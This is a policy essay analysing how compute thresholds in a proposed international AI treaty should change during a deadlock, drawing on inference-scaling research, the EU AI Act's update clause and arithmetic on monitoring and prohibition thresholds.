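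*More compute, more capability*, a study by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), measured the effect on models released up to April 2026. It estimated the longest computer-security tasks that a model could complete 80% of the time, with length measured by how long a skilled human would need. For frontier models, this length rose from about 2 hours to 14 hours when researchers raised the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens per task. (A token is a word or part of a word.) On a healthcare benchmark, however, every model's performance levelled off within its usual budget. AISI thinks more compute helps most when an agent can check its own work, for instance by running code.

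So for some skills, capping training compute does not cap capability. Whether that makes the level of the cap unimportant is a separate question.

### Ord's warning and its softer second version

The philosopher Toby Ord set out the case against training thresholds in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025). He distinguished inference at deployment, when somebody pays for extra reasoning to complete a task, from inference during training, when a developer uses extra reasoning to produce training material for the next model.

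For deployment, Ord offered a rule of thumb that each tenfold increase in inference compute has about the same effect as 0.7 orders of magnitude more pre-training compute. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP and given 10,000 times the usual inference compute might perform like one trained with 10^27. A model at the treaty's limit would then match one trained with a thousand times the permitted compute. Ord wrote that rapid growth in deployment inference would "derail" governance by training thresholds.

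In October 2025 the research organisation GovAI published a revised version, *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025). It keeps the example but claims only that such growth could "potentially undermine" the thresholds, and a heading that referred to "breaking" the strategy now refers to complicating it. Ord adds that models trained with a lot of compute also benefit from inference, and that the most capable models will probably still be among them. He therefore sees no need to abandon thresholds entirely. In both versions, he acknowledges that extra inference often stops helping at some point, though developers keep pushing that point further out.

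Ord is less sure about the effects of inference during training. It might supply better data and let pre-training grow again, or it might let developers improve their models rapidly out of public view.

### What a tenfold gain does to the right threshold

Suppose extra inference makes every model perform as if it had *m* times its actual training compute. A threshold of *T* then permits capabilities that would once have required up to *m* × *T*. If the parties cut *T* tenfold, that ceiling also falls tenfold, whatever *m* is. A large *m* means the parties should have chosen a lower threshold, but it still matters whether the threshold falls or rises over time.

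Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* estimates *m* for the first reasoning models. Epoch fitted a curve relating the pre-training compute of OpenAI's GPT models to their test scores, then used it to estimate how much compute GPT-4o, probably o1's base model, would have needed to match o1. On GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, GPT-4o would have needed about nine times as much. Across GPQA, the MATH benchmark and a mock version of the AIME mathematics competition, the compute-equivalent gain was around 10x, with estimates from 1x to 100x. The reasoning models probably took less than 20% more compute to train.

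Using two versions of Anthropic's Claude, Epoch attributes about half of that gain to the additional training that teaches a model to reason and half to longer thinking during inference. Because the gains multiply, an even split of a 10x gain would be about 3.2x each. Ord measured the split in percentage points and gave longer thinking a larger share, 63% on GPQA Diamond and 92% on the mock AIME. The split matters because a treaty's limit on post-training can restrict the additional training but not the longer thinking.

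A 10x gain equals about 2.1 years of algorithmic progress at 3x a year, or 1.3 years at 6x. In the earlier example, where the best threshold was 10^24.7 FLOP, an unexpected 10x gain would lower it to 10^23.7. The parties could correct for that gain with one cut, if they could agree on it. A default that fell 3x a year would take just over two years to make the same correction, on top of the time it needed to offset ordinary progress.

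Continuing gains from inference are harder to handle. If inference brought another 10x every two years while algorithms improved 3x a year, the parties would have to lower the threshold about 9.5x a year to keep the ceiling constant. The threshold would also become a worse guide to danger, because models trained with the same compute could differ greatly depending on how people ran them.

The 3x estimate predates reasoning models, so this gain comes on top of it. Later estimates, such as those in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, already include some of the gain, so adding all of it to them would count part of it twice.

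### How far inference can replace training

Ruiloba Portilla (2026) replies to Ord in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*. He wrote the paper as part of a MIRI fellowship, but its conclusions are his own. He cites Epoch's 10x figure, then examines published benchmark results grouped by training compute and tokens used. Models with more training compute scored higher at any given number of tokens. Additional tokens helped less and less until they stopped helping, and this was true of the models released in every period he examined.

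He concludes that cutting training compute by a factor of ten requires about 25 times as much inference compute, or 1.4 orders of magnitude. His main example implies a smaller increase. To score 70% on GPQA Diamond, models trained with about 10^24 FLOP needed 1.6 million tokens, while models trained with about 10^25 needed 111,300, a difference of a factor of 14, or 1.2 orders of magnitude. Smaller models also usually do less arithmetic per token, so the difference in compute may be smaller still.

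Ruiloba Portilla's exchange rate is consistent with Ord's example of a 10^24 FLOP model performing like a 10^27 one, although he thinks his results slightly undermine it. His rate of 1.4 orders of magnitude of inference for one of training is almost exactly Ord's rule of thumb stated the other way round. At that rate, 10,000 times the inference would bring a 10^24 FLOP model up to about 10^26.9. The levelling off of gains from inference could undermine the example if it sets in well before 10,000x.

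The data are too limited to show where that happens. They come mostly from science and mathematics tests, rely on estimates of training compute for most closed models, and leave out sampling many answers and filtering them. On most of the tests, the number of tokens at which scores peaked has also grown over time. Results on AISI's longer tasks suggest that current models can use far more tokens. About 8% of its narrower security tasks were solved only when the budget reached 10 million tokens or more, and the newest models were still improving beyond 100 million.

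Some evidence suggests that inference compute helps better-trained models more. Ruiloba Portilla compares two OpenAI models released together, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b. The smaller took about 5.5 × 10^23 FLOP to train and the larger nine times as much, so they fall on either side of the draft treaties' prohibition threshold. As the models used more tokens, the larger one's score rose 5.15 times as fast as the smaller one's on SciCode, a scientific programming test. The smaller one gained more on tau2-bench, which tests agents that use tools. The larger model generally had the advantage on harder tests, but each comparison uses only two settings of reasoning effort.

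Similarly, AISI found that newer models got more out of a large inference budget than older ones, although they did worse than their predecessors on 10% to 30% of individual tasks. But newer models don't always use more training compute. GPT-5 used less than GPT-4.5 because OpenAI concentrated on post-training a smaller model, according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*. So under a frozen threshold, developers might learn to build lawful models that make better use of inference each year, within whatever limit the treaty sets on post-training.

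### Who would pay for the extra inference

A developer pays for training once, but somebody pays for inference every time a model does a task. If inference stayed expensive, few people could use it to make up for a lower training threshold.

Ord expects the expense to persist. He argues that reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error training behind reasoning models, helps mainly by letting a model use longer outputs. He estimates that developers need 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning to match what 100 times as much inference achieves. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts much of this but doubts that the expense will persist. It also doubts the 10,000x figure, which Ord derived from the slopes of OpenAI charts with no numbers on the horizontal axis.

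Epoch's main point is that any given capability soon gets cheaper. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to solve 27% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. By December, GPT-5.2 could do it with about 5 million, at roughly a third of the cost. Epoch estimates that costs fall very roughly 5x to 10x a year overall, so a task that costs $50,000 today might cost $500 in two years at the faster rate. Ruiloba Portilla's median estimate, for running a broad index of tests, is 73x a year, or 27x if he weights the estimates by their precision and leaves out one unusual group of models.

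A related dispute is whether agents built on the newest models manage longer tasks only because people spend more on them. In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, Ord sees moderate evidence that agents' hourly cost is rising. Redwood Research, an AI safety group, finds no rise relative to the cost of human labour. Even with spending capped at 1/32 of what a human would cost, the length of the tasks agents could complete doubled about every three months. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* explains that a bigger job takes more tokens for the same reason that it takes a person more hours, and that only a rise in cost relative to the human's counts as buying capability with inference.

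Epoch and Redwood have the better evidence for today's market, but costs would probably fall more slowly under a treaty. Part of the decline comes from better chips and from distilling new frontier models into smaller ones, and the agreement Scher and colleagues propose would restrict both. Epoch also warns that distilled models tend to do better on benchmarks than on other tasks.

Extra inference compute weakens a strict threshold's protection against rare misuse more than it relieves the burden on ordinary users, because the added cost grows with the number of tasks. Suppose the parties cut the threshold tenfold, and users make up for it with 14 to 25 times as many tokens. A task that cost $10 would then cost $140 to $250. Someone who wanted help with a single attack would barely notice the increase, but a hospital using the model once for each of 100,000 patients would see its bill rise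 from $1 million to at least $14 million. For the same reason, extra inference does less to weaken the protection against dangers that need scale, such as thousands of agents doing AI research around the clock.

### Where the inference would run

Barnett suggests that if dangerous amounts of inference take a lot of compute, they may be feasible only on large clusters, which a treaty would already monitor.

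A rough calculation supports this for mass use but not for a single task. Generating a token takes about two FLOP per parameter used, and the larger gpt-oss model uses 5.1 billion parameters per token, so 50 million tokens would take about 5 × 10^17 FLOP. The sixteen H100s that MIRI would leave unmonitored could do that in under an hour, even at a hundredth of the efficiency MIRI assumes for training. (One unbroken chain of reasoning would take longer, because a model writes its tokens one after another.) At that rate, ten thousand such tasks would take the cluster about a year.

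Monitoring a large cluster for illegal training would not stop inference on it either. Barnett's plan lets people keep running existing models, so if heavy inference made those models dangerous, inspectors would also have to control what the chips ran. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) rates twenty ways of governing inference and finds that commercial technology already exists to support fifteen of them. None would be adequate against a capable state that wanted to cheat, which is a serious weakness in a treaty between states.

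### What counts as training compute

Inference during training can turn compute-heavy reasoning into a lasting ability of the model. Ord's example is AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's 2017 Go program. Its neural network suggested promising moves, and a search procedure called the network thousands of times to find better ones. DeepMind then trained the network to predict the results of the search, and repeated the cycle. With search, the finished program had a rating of about 5,185, far above the best humans, who are rated in the low 3,000s. It still reached 3,055 without search.

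Ord wrote in October 2025 that nobody had yet been seen doing this successfully with language models, and that the process might stall after a few rounds. Ruiloba Portilla cannot observe it either, but he finds that the conditions for it are in place. Generating good reasoning is getting much cheaper, partly because developers now train smaller models on more text than would be optimal if only the training budget mattered. A single round of something similar has probably happened already. In *The promise of reasoning models*, Epoch AI suspects that xAI trained the non-reasoning version of Grok 3 on the outputs of reasoning models.

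Whether a threshold limits the use of inference to generate training data depends on how it defines training compute. Suppose a developer generates training text with 5 × 10^23 FLOP of inference and then trains a model on it with 8 × 10^23 FLOP. Under a ban at 10^24 FLOP, the run is illegal if both steps count, because the total is 1.3 × 10^24, but legal if only the second step counts.

The EU defines training compute broadly. Recital 111 of its AI Act counts the computation developers use to improve a model before deployment, including pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines cover the same activities, according to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*. Regulators also include the compute used to develop the original model when deciding whether a distilled model counts as general-purpose, according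 to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). According to Ord, reinforcement learning for xAI's Grok 4 took roughly as much compute as pre-training, so a definition limited to pre-training would have missed about half the total.

If the definition of training compute includes the computation used to produce training data, lowering the threshold also limits how much reasoning a developer can turn into such data. A definition that covers only the final training run gives developers a reason to respond to a lower threshold by moving computation out of that run and into producing data for it. The broader definition is harder to enforce, though, because inspectors can watch a training run but may not be able to tell how much computation went into a data set that the developer bought from somebody else.

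### Rules for inference itself

In his original paper, Ord considered counting deployment inference toward the threshold but saw a serious problem. The threshold would then depend on how people used models, rather than regulating the models themselves as dangerous objects. He instead suggested a second, lower training threshold for models that developers had post-trained to benefit from heavy inference. The draft treaties already include something similar, a limit of 10^23 FLOP on post-training.

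In *The Inference Gap*, a paper at the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, Caparelli Piochi proposed three additions to the EU's rules. Providers would declare the largest reasoning budget a user could set for each call to a model. Evaluators would test for dangerous capabilities at that maximum and at lower budgets. For high-risk uses, providers would also keep complete records of the model's reasoning for auditors.

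His leading example is DeepSeek-R1, which matched o1 after training on only about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP. But o1 is a reasoning model too, so the comparison is better evidence of efficient training than of inference making up for less training. Another problem is that the first proposal limits each call but not the total, and an agent may call a model hundreds of times during a task. Caparelli Piochi acknowledges that a declared budget works only where the provider controls the hardware. People running downloaded weights could ignore it. He also acknowledges that a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached its answer.

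Testing at several budgets is the most useful of the three during a deadlock. Both later treaty drafts let evaluators test models from declared runs, so the technical staff could probably raise the token budget without asking the council for a new threshold. The token budget can greatly affect the result. One of AISI's simulated cyberattacks would take an expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens. Evaluators who stopped at 2.5 million would have concluded that the models couldn't do it, and the parties might then have set the threshold too high. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) recommends reporting capability across a range of inference budgets for this reason.

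### When the direction matters less, as much or more

How much the direction matters depends on whether inference helps models with little training compute more than it helps models with a lot. Suppose the parties let a threshold rise from 10^24 to 10^25 FLOP. The figures below are illustrative:

| Gain from inference at 10^24 FLOP | Gain from inference at 10^25 FLOP | Rise in the capability ceiling, as a factor of training compute |
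|---|---|---|
| 10x | 10x | 10x |
| 30x | 10x | 3.3x |
| 10x | 30x | 30x |

If both models gain equally from inference compute, the direction matters as much as it would without those gains. It stops mattering only if the smaller model gains ten times as much as the larger one. Ruiloba Portilla's data are evidence against that extreme, since models with more training compute stayed ahead at every inference budget. On hard programming tasks, the last row may be more accurate, in which case a loosening threshold would do more damage than the rise in training compute suggests.

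The direction matters less where a user has only a few tasks, can check the answers automatically and can afford many more tokens. Finding flaws in software fits this description fairly well. Work with slow or unreliable feedback, such as laboratory biology, probably fits it less well, so training compute may remain a better guide to danger there. A narrow definition of training compute would also make the direction matter less, because developers could use compute that doesn't count toward the limit to improve a model.

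No default changes how long people may run models that predate the treaty. If users learn to get much more out of those models, a new lawful model will have to outperform that higher level before it adds any danger, so the choice between a falling and a frozen threshold will start to matter later. But by then, governments may have to control inference on models they can no longer recall.

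## Falling, frozen, rising and split defaults compared

Suppose a treaty bans training above 10^24 FLOP, and the parties then fail for three years to agree on a new figure. The threshold could fall to a third of its level each year, stay the same, or triple each year. Let *r* be the factor by which it changes each year (1/3, 1 or 3), and let *g* again be the factor by which the compute needed for a given capability falls each year. After *t* years, the capability ceiling, in FLOP at the starting efficiency, is 10^24 × (*r* × *g*)^*t*.

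| Default | Threshold after three years | Ceiling if *g* is 3 | Ceiling if *g* is 10 | Time for sixteen H100s to reach the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falling 3x a year | 3.7 × 10^22 | 10^24 | 3.7 × 10^25 | 27 days |
| Frozen | 10^24 | 2.7 × 10^25 | 10^27 | 2 years |
| Rising 3x a year | 2.7 × 10^25 | 7.3 × 10^26 | 2.7 × 10^28 | 54 years |

The rate of progress matters about as much as the direction of the default. A falling threshold with algorithms improving 10x a year permits more capable models than a frozen threshold with algorithms improving 3x a year. If a research ban held progress to 1.5x a year, the falling default would cut the ceiling to an eighth of its starting level, and developers could no longer legally train models as good as those they trained when the treaty began.

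If algorithmic efficiency improves 3x a year, new lawful models would match a model trained with 10^26 FLOP, close to the size of today's largest runs, after about 4.2 years under a frozen threshold and 2.1 years under a rising one, but never under a falling one. If it improves 10x a year, they would match that model after 2 years under the frozen threshold, 1.4 under the rising one and 3.8 under the falling one.

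A rise of 3x a year is also faster than cheaper hardware alone could justify. A threshold that rose 1.5x a year, just enough to offset cheaper hardware, would reach 3.4 × 10^24 FLOP after three years. Its ceiling would be 9.1 × 10^25 if algorithms improved 3x a year.

The falling default has the opposite problem over longer periods. Scher and colleagues think a halt might have to last decades. After ten years of falling 3x a year, the threshold would be about 1.7 × 10^19 FLOP, which a single H100 could reach in under five hours.

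### Matching the direction to the duty

A university could lawfully train a harmless model with 5 × 10^23 FLOP when the treaty begins. If the ban's threshold fell 3x a year, the university would lose that right in less than eight months. If the falling threshold only triggered a duty to report, the university would have to fill in a form and perhaps wait for an inspector, but it could still train the model.

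Heim and Koessler want compute thresholds to serve as a first filter. Crossing one would require a developer to notify the regulator and test the model, and the results would determine which safeguards the model needed. They compare this with American ecological risk assessments, in which a contaminant above a certain concentration triggers a fuller investigation. A regulator may require some precautions based on compute alone, but the developer should be able to drop them if the model turns out to be safe.

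Catching a harmless model with a reporting threshold is a fairly minor mistake, because testing can clear it. Missing a dangerous model is worse, since it may go untested. This is a reason not to let the threshold rise simply because the parties are deadlocked. It is a weaker reason to make the threshold fall, because inspectors won't have time for the other models unless the threshold excludes most harmless ones. Freezing it is a reasonable compromise for a few years.

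A ban makes compute the final test of whether a model may be trained, which Heim and Koessler generally advise against. Lowering a prohibition threshold unnecessarily therefore does more harm than lowering a reporting threshold unnecessarily. The mistake is also harder to discover, because nobody may train and test the banned models.

Heim and Koessler make an exception for thresholds so high that they affect only a few well-resourced actors. For instance, they would let compute alone determine which large cloud providers must check their customers' identities. A ban at 10^24 FLOP arguably comes close to this exception at first, but it moves further away every year if the threshold falls. A falling threshold steadily increases the burden on small developers, so the case for it depends on the danger of the models it would stop.

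Heim and Koessler also hold that, all else equal, stricter requirements should have higher thresholds. This is more about where a threshold is set than which way it moves, but it rules out letting the threshold for a ban fall to the reporting threshold.

### What existing update clauses imply

Article 51(3) of the EU's AI Act requires the European Commission to amend the 10^25 FLOP threshold when necessary for it to "reflect the state of the art", but does not specify whether to raise or lower it (European Commission, *Article 51*).

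The clause can reasonably be read as a duty to raise the number. The Act defines "high impact capabilities" by comparison with the most advanced models and names no date for the comparison, so Heim and Koessler conclude that the threshold should follow the frontier. In a reposted copy of its questions and answers, the European Commission similarly says that updates may ensure the threshold "continues to single out the most advanced models".

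However, the European Commission's *Recital 111*, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, adds that thresholds should strongly predict a model's capabilities and systemic risk. If a given level of capability stays equally risky, better algorithms are therefore a reason to lower the threshold.

Within two and a half years, the two readings of the same clause could support thresholds almost 900 times apart. If 10^25 FLOP was right in late 2023, a threshold that tracked the largest training runs, growing fivefold a year, would have risen to about 5.6 × 10^26 FLOP over that period. A threshold that tracked a fixed level of capability, with algorithms improving 3x a year, would have fallen to about 6.4 × 10^23 FLOP.

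The Commission has not changed the threshold. By August 2025 it was planning to brief EU governments on an update, according to MLex's *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold*. In February 2026, LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) cited an internal note that listed a review of the threshold among the Commission's priorities for the year. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that the Commission had still not committed to a change, although experts and EU governments had urged one. He also reported that tens of models were likely to exceed the threshold in the coming months.

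The EU made its first substantive amendment to the AI Act in July 2026, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), but the amended text keeps the threshold at 10^25 FLOP. In late November, the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* listed evaluations, cyber risk and loss of control among the subjects discussed, but did not mention a new threshold. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, also reported no change from that month's AI Board meeting. The threshold therefore appears unchanged as of early December 2026.

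The Commission could have proposed a new number without a rival government's consent, but it left the old one in place. Treaty drafters should therefore expect a number to last longer than they intend, even without a formal veto. A duty to review the threshold "when necessary" does little to prevent this, because the reviewer can always decide that a change is not yet necessary.

A frozen threshold does less harm in the EU than it would in a treaty ban, because the Commission can correct mistakes in individual cases. It can classify a model below 10^25 FLOP as posing systemic risk, and the developer of a model above that threshold can argue that its model does not. If a treaty's inspectors had similar powers over the monitoring threshold, which way it moved during a deadlock would matter less.

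The 2023 US executive order, since revoked, also directed the responsible official to update its reporting threshold regularly, but didn't specify whether to raise or lower it. Miotti expects the thresholds in his treaty to fall as algorithms improve. The difference makes some sense because he was drafting a ban meant to limit capability, while the EU and US thresholds are used to identify developers that warrant a regulator's attention.

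Heim and Koessler also mention a threshold that automatically follows the highest-compute model or stays at a tenth of its compute, unless regulators override the formula. This could work for a reporting duty, but under a ban it becomes circular. If the formula counted only new lawful models, none could exceed the existing threshold, so setting the next threshold at a tenth of the highest model's compute would cut it at least tenfold at every update. If the formula also counted older models, the threshold could jump above 10^25 FLOP at the first update, since the largest of them probably used more than 10^26.

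### Moving the two thresholds separately

Since the prohibition and monitoring thresholds serve different purposes, the parties could give them different defaults. The combinations below are hypothetical, not terms from the three draft treaties. All start with a ban at 10^24 FLOP and monitoring from 10^22 FLOP, and run for three years. The last column gives the most capable model that a developer could train without telling anybody, measured by the FLOP needed to train it at the starting efficiency.

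| Prohibition threshold | Monitoring threshold | Ratio between them | Unmonitored ceiling at 3x / 10x a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falls 3x a year to 3.7 × 10^22 | Frozen at 10^22 | 3.7 | 2.7 × 10^23 / 10^25 |
| Falls 3x a year to 3.7 × 10^22 | Rises 1.5x a year to 3.4 × 10^22 | 1.1 | 9.1 × 10^23 / 3.4 × 10^25 |
| Frozen at 10^24 | Falls 3x a year to 3.7 × 10^20 | 2,700 | 10^22 / 3.7 × 10^23 |
| Frozen at 10^24 | Rises 1.5x a year to 3.4 × 10^22 | 30 | 9.1 × 10^23 / 3.4 × 10^25 |

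A split default, in which the ban threshold falls while the monitoring threshold rises to offset cheaper hardware, would restrict dangerous runs more tightly and spare small developers some paperwork. But the two thresholds would almost meet after three years, leaving hardly any lawful runs for inspectors to examine. A run of 3 × 10^22 FLOP would then need no approval, while a run of 4 × 10^22 would be illegal.

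A frozen ban with a falling monitoring threshold would let inspectors monitor the widest range of training runs. They would learn about smaller runs as those runs became more capable, and nobody would lose the right to train a model. But sixteen H100s could reach 3.7 × 10^20 FLOP in about six and a half hours. With a threshold that low, inspectors would depend on developers to declare their own runs, and requiring written approval for each one would probably be unworkable.

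Freezing the monitoring threshold avoids that problem, but its downside depends heavily on the rate of progress. At 3x a year, the best unmonitored model after three years would still be weaker than the best model developers could lawfully train at the start. At 10x a year, it would match a model from a training run ten times larger than the original ban allowed.

The parties could also set separate thresholds for declaring a run and for obtaining approval. For example, developers could declare every run above 10^22 FLOP throughout a deadlock but need approval only above a higher threshold, which could rise as hardware became cheaper. Inspectors would then still know about smaller runs without reviewing each one before it began. This follows Heim and Koessler's principle that a stricter duty should have a higher threshold. However, it relies on honest declarations, and the parties would have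 to agree to it before the deadlock.

### A stop at the lowest level inspectors can verify

A falling threshold needs a floor, because inspectors cannot enforce a ban on runs too small for them to find. Suppose they cannot reliably locate clusters of up to sixteen H100s but would notice one of that size if it trained a model for long enough. A sixteen-H100 cluster performs about 5 × 10^23 FLOP a year, so the lowest enforceable threshold is that amount multiplied by the length, in years, of the shortest run that inspectors would notice.

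If the shortest run they would notice lasts six months, the ban threshold should stop falling at 2.5 × 10^23 FLOP. Falling by a factor of three each year, it would get there after about fifteen months. If they could notice a run of only one month, the threshold could fall to about 4.2 × 10^22 FLOP, which would take almost three years. Nobody appears to have measured how long a run would have to be for them to notice it, so either figure would be a guess.

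The falling ban gives useful but temporary protection, because better algorithms start raising the ceiling again once the ban stops falling. If it stops at 2.5 × 10^23 FLOP and algorithms improve 3x a year, the ceiling after three years would be about 6.8 × 10^24 FLOP, compared with 2.7 × 10^25 under a ban frozen from the start. The fall therefore keeps the ceiling from rising for fifteen months, and afterwards holds it to a quarter of the level a freeze would allow.

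Better monitoring could lower the stop. If the parties halved the permitted size of unmonitored clusters, the stop could fall by half too, which would hold the ceiling steady for nearly eight more months at 3x a year. Scher and colleagues also want to develop tamper-resistant mechanisms on chips that would distinguish training from the use of existing models. These would spare inspectors some routine work but would not help them find unknown clusters. The stop would have to be higher if inspectors could not detect links between small clusters, because four clusters working together at full efficiency could finish a run in about six weeks that would take one of them six months.

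The treaty should state the stop as a number. If it set the stop at "the lowest verifiable level" instead, the parties could spend the deadlock arguing about what that level was.

The stop would also have to be well above the monitoring threshold, so that inspectors could still examine some lawful models between the two. A ban threshold that stopped at 2.5 × 10^23 FLOP would be 25 times a monitoring threshold frozen at 10^22. A stop at 4.2 × 10^22 would leave inspectors much less to examine.

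### How the default changes the bargaining

A government has little reason to compromise if it prefers the default to any likely deal. Under a falling default, a government that wants tighter limits can block every proposal and get a lower threshold each year. Under a rising default, a government that wants larger training runs can get a higher threshold the same way. A frozen threshold suits governments that like the existing number at first, but as algorithms improve, it increasingly favours those that want more capable models.

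In the earlier example, the cautious government began by wanting a threshold of 10^24.7 FLOP (the actual threshold), and the relaxed government wanted 10^26. If algorithms improve 3x a year and the default falls equally fast, the cautious government gets what it wants every year and never needs to negotiate.

If the threshold stays frozen for three years, the relaxed government will want about 10^24.6 and may accept a cut. But because it considers the two errors equally bad, it would reject any threshold below about half the existing one. The cautious government, which by then will want about 10^23.3, would gain little from the agreement.

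A threshold that rose 3x a year would reach about 10^26.1, which is too loose even for the relaxed government. That government would accept the cautious government's figure of 10^23.3 rather than keep the default. In principle, a rising default could therefore lead to the strictest deal. That would be dangerous, because developers could train much more capable models before the deal, and setting a new threshold would not recall them.

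A falling or rising threshold could also drive a government out of the treaty, but the threat to leave is probably stronger when the threshold is falling. A government that wants larger training runs can allow them once it has left. One that wants smaller runs can already restrict its own developers, and leaving would not restrain anyone else. It can still threaten to make the treaty collapse, particularly if it is one of only two major powers in it, but it would then lose the remaining limits on its rival.

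A steep fall might therefore end in less restriction than a freeze. Sanctions and other penalties could discourage governments from leaving. Stopping the fall at 2.5 × 10^23 FLOP would also help, because governments would know from the start that their permitted compute could shrink by at most a factor of four.
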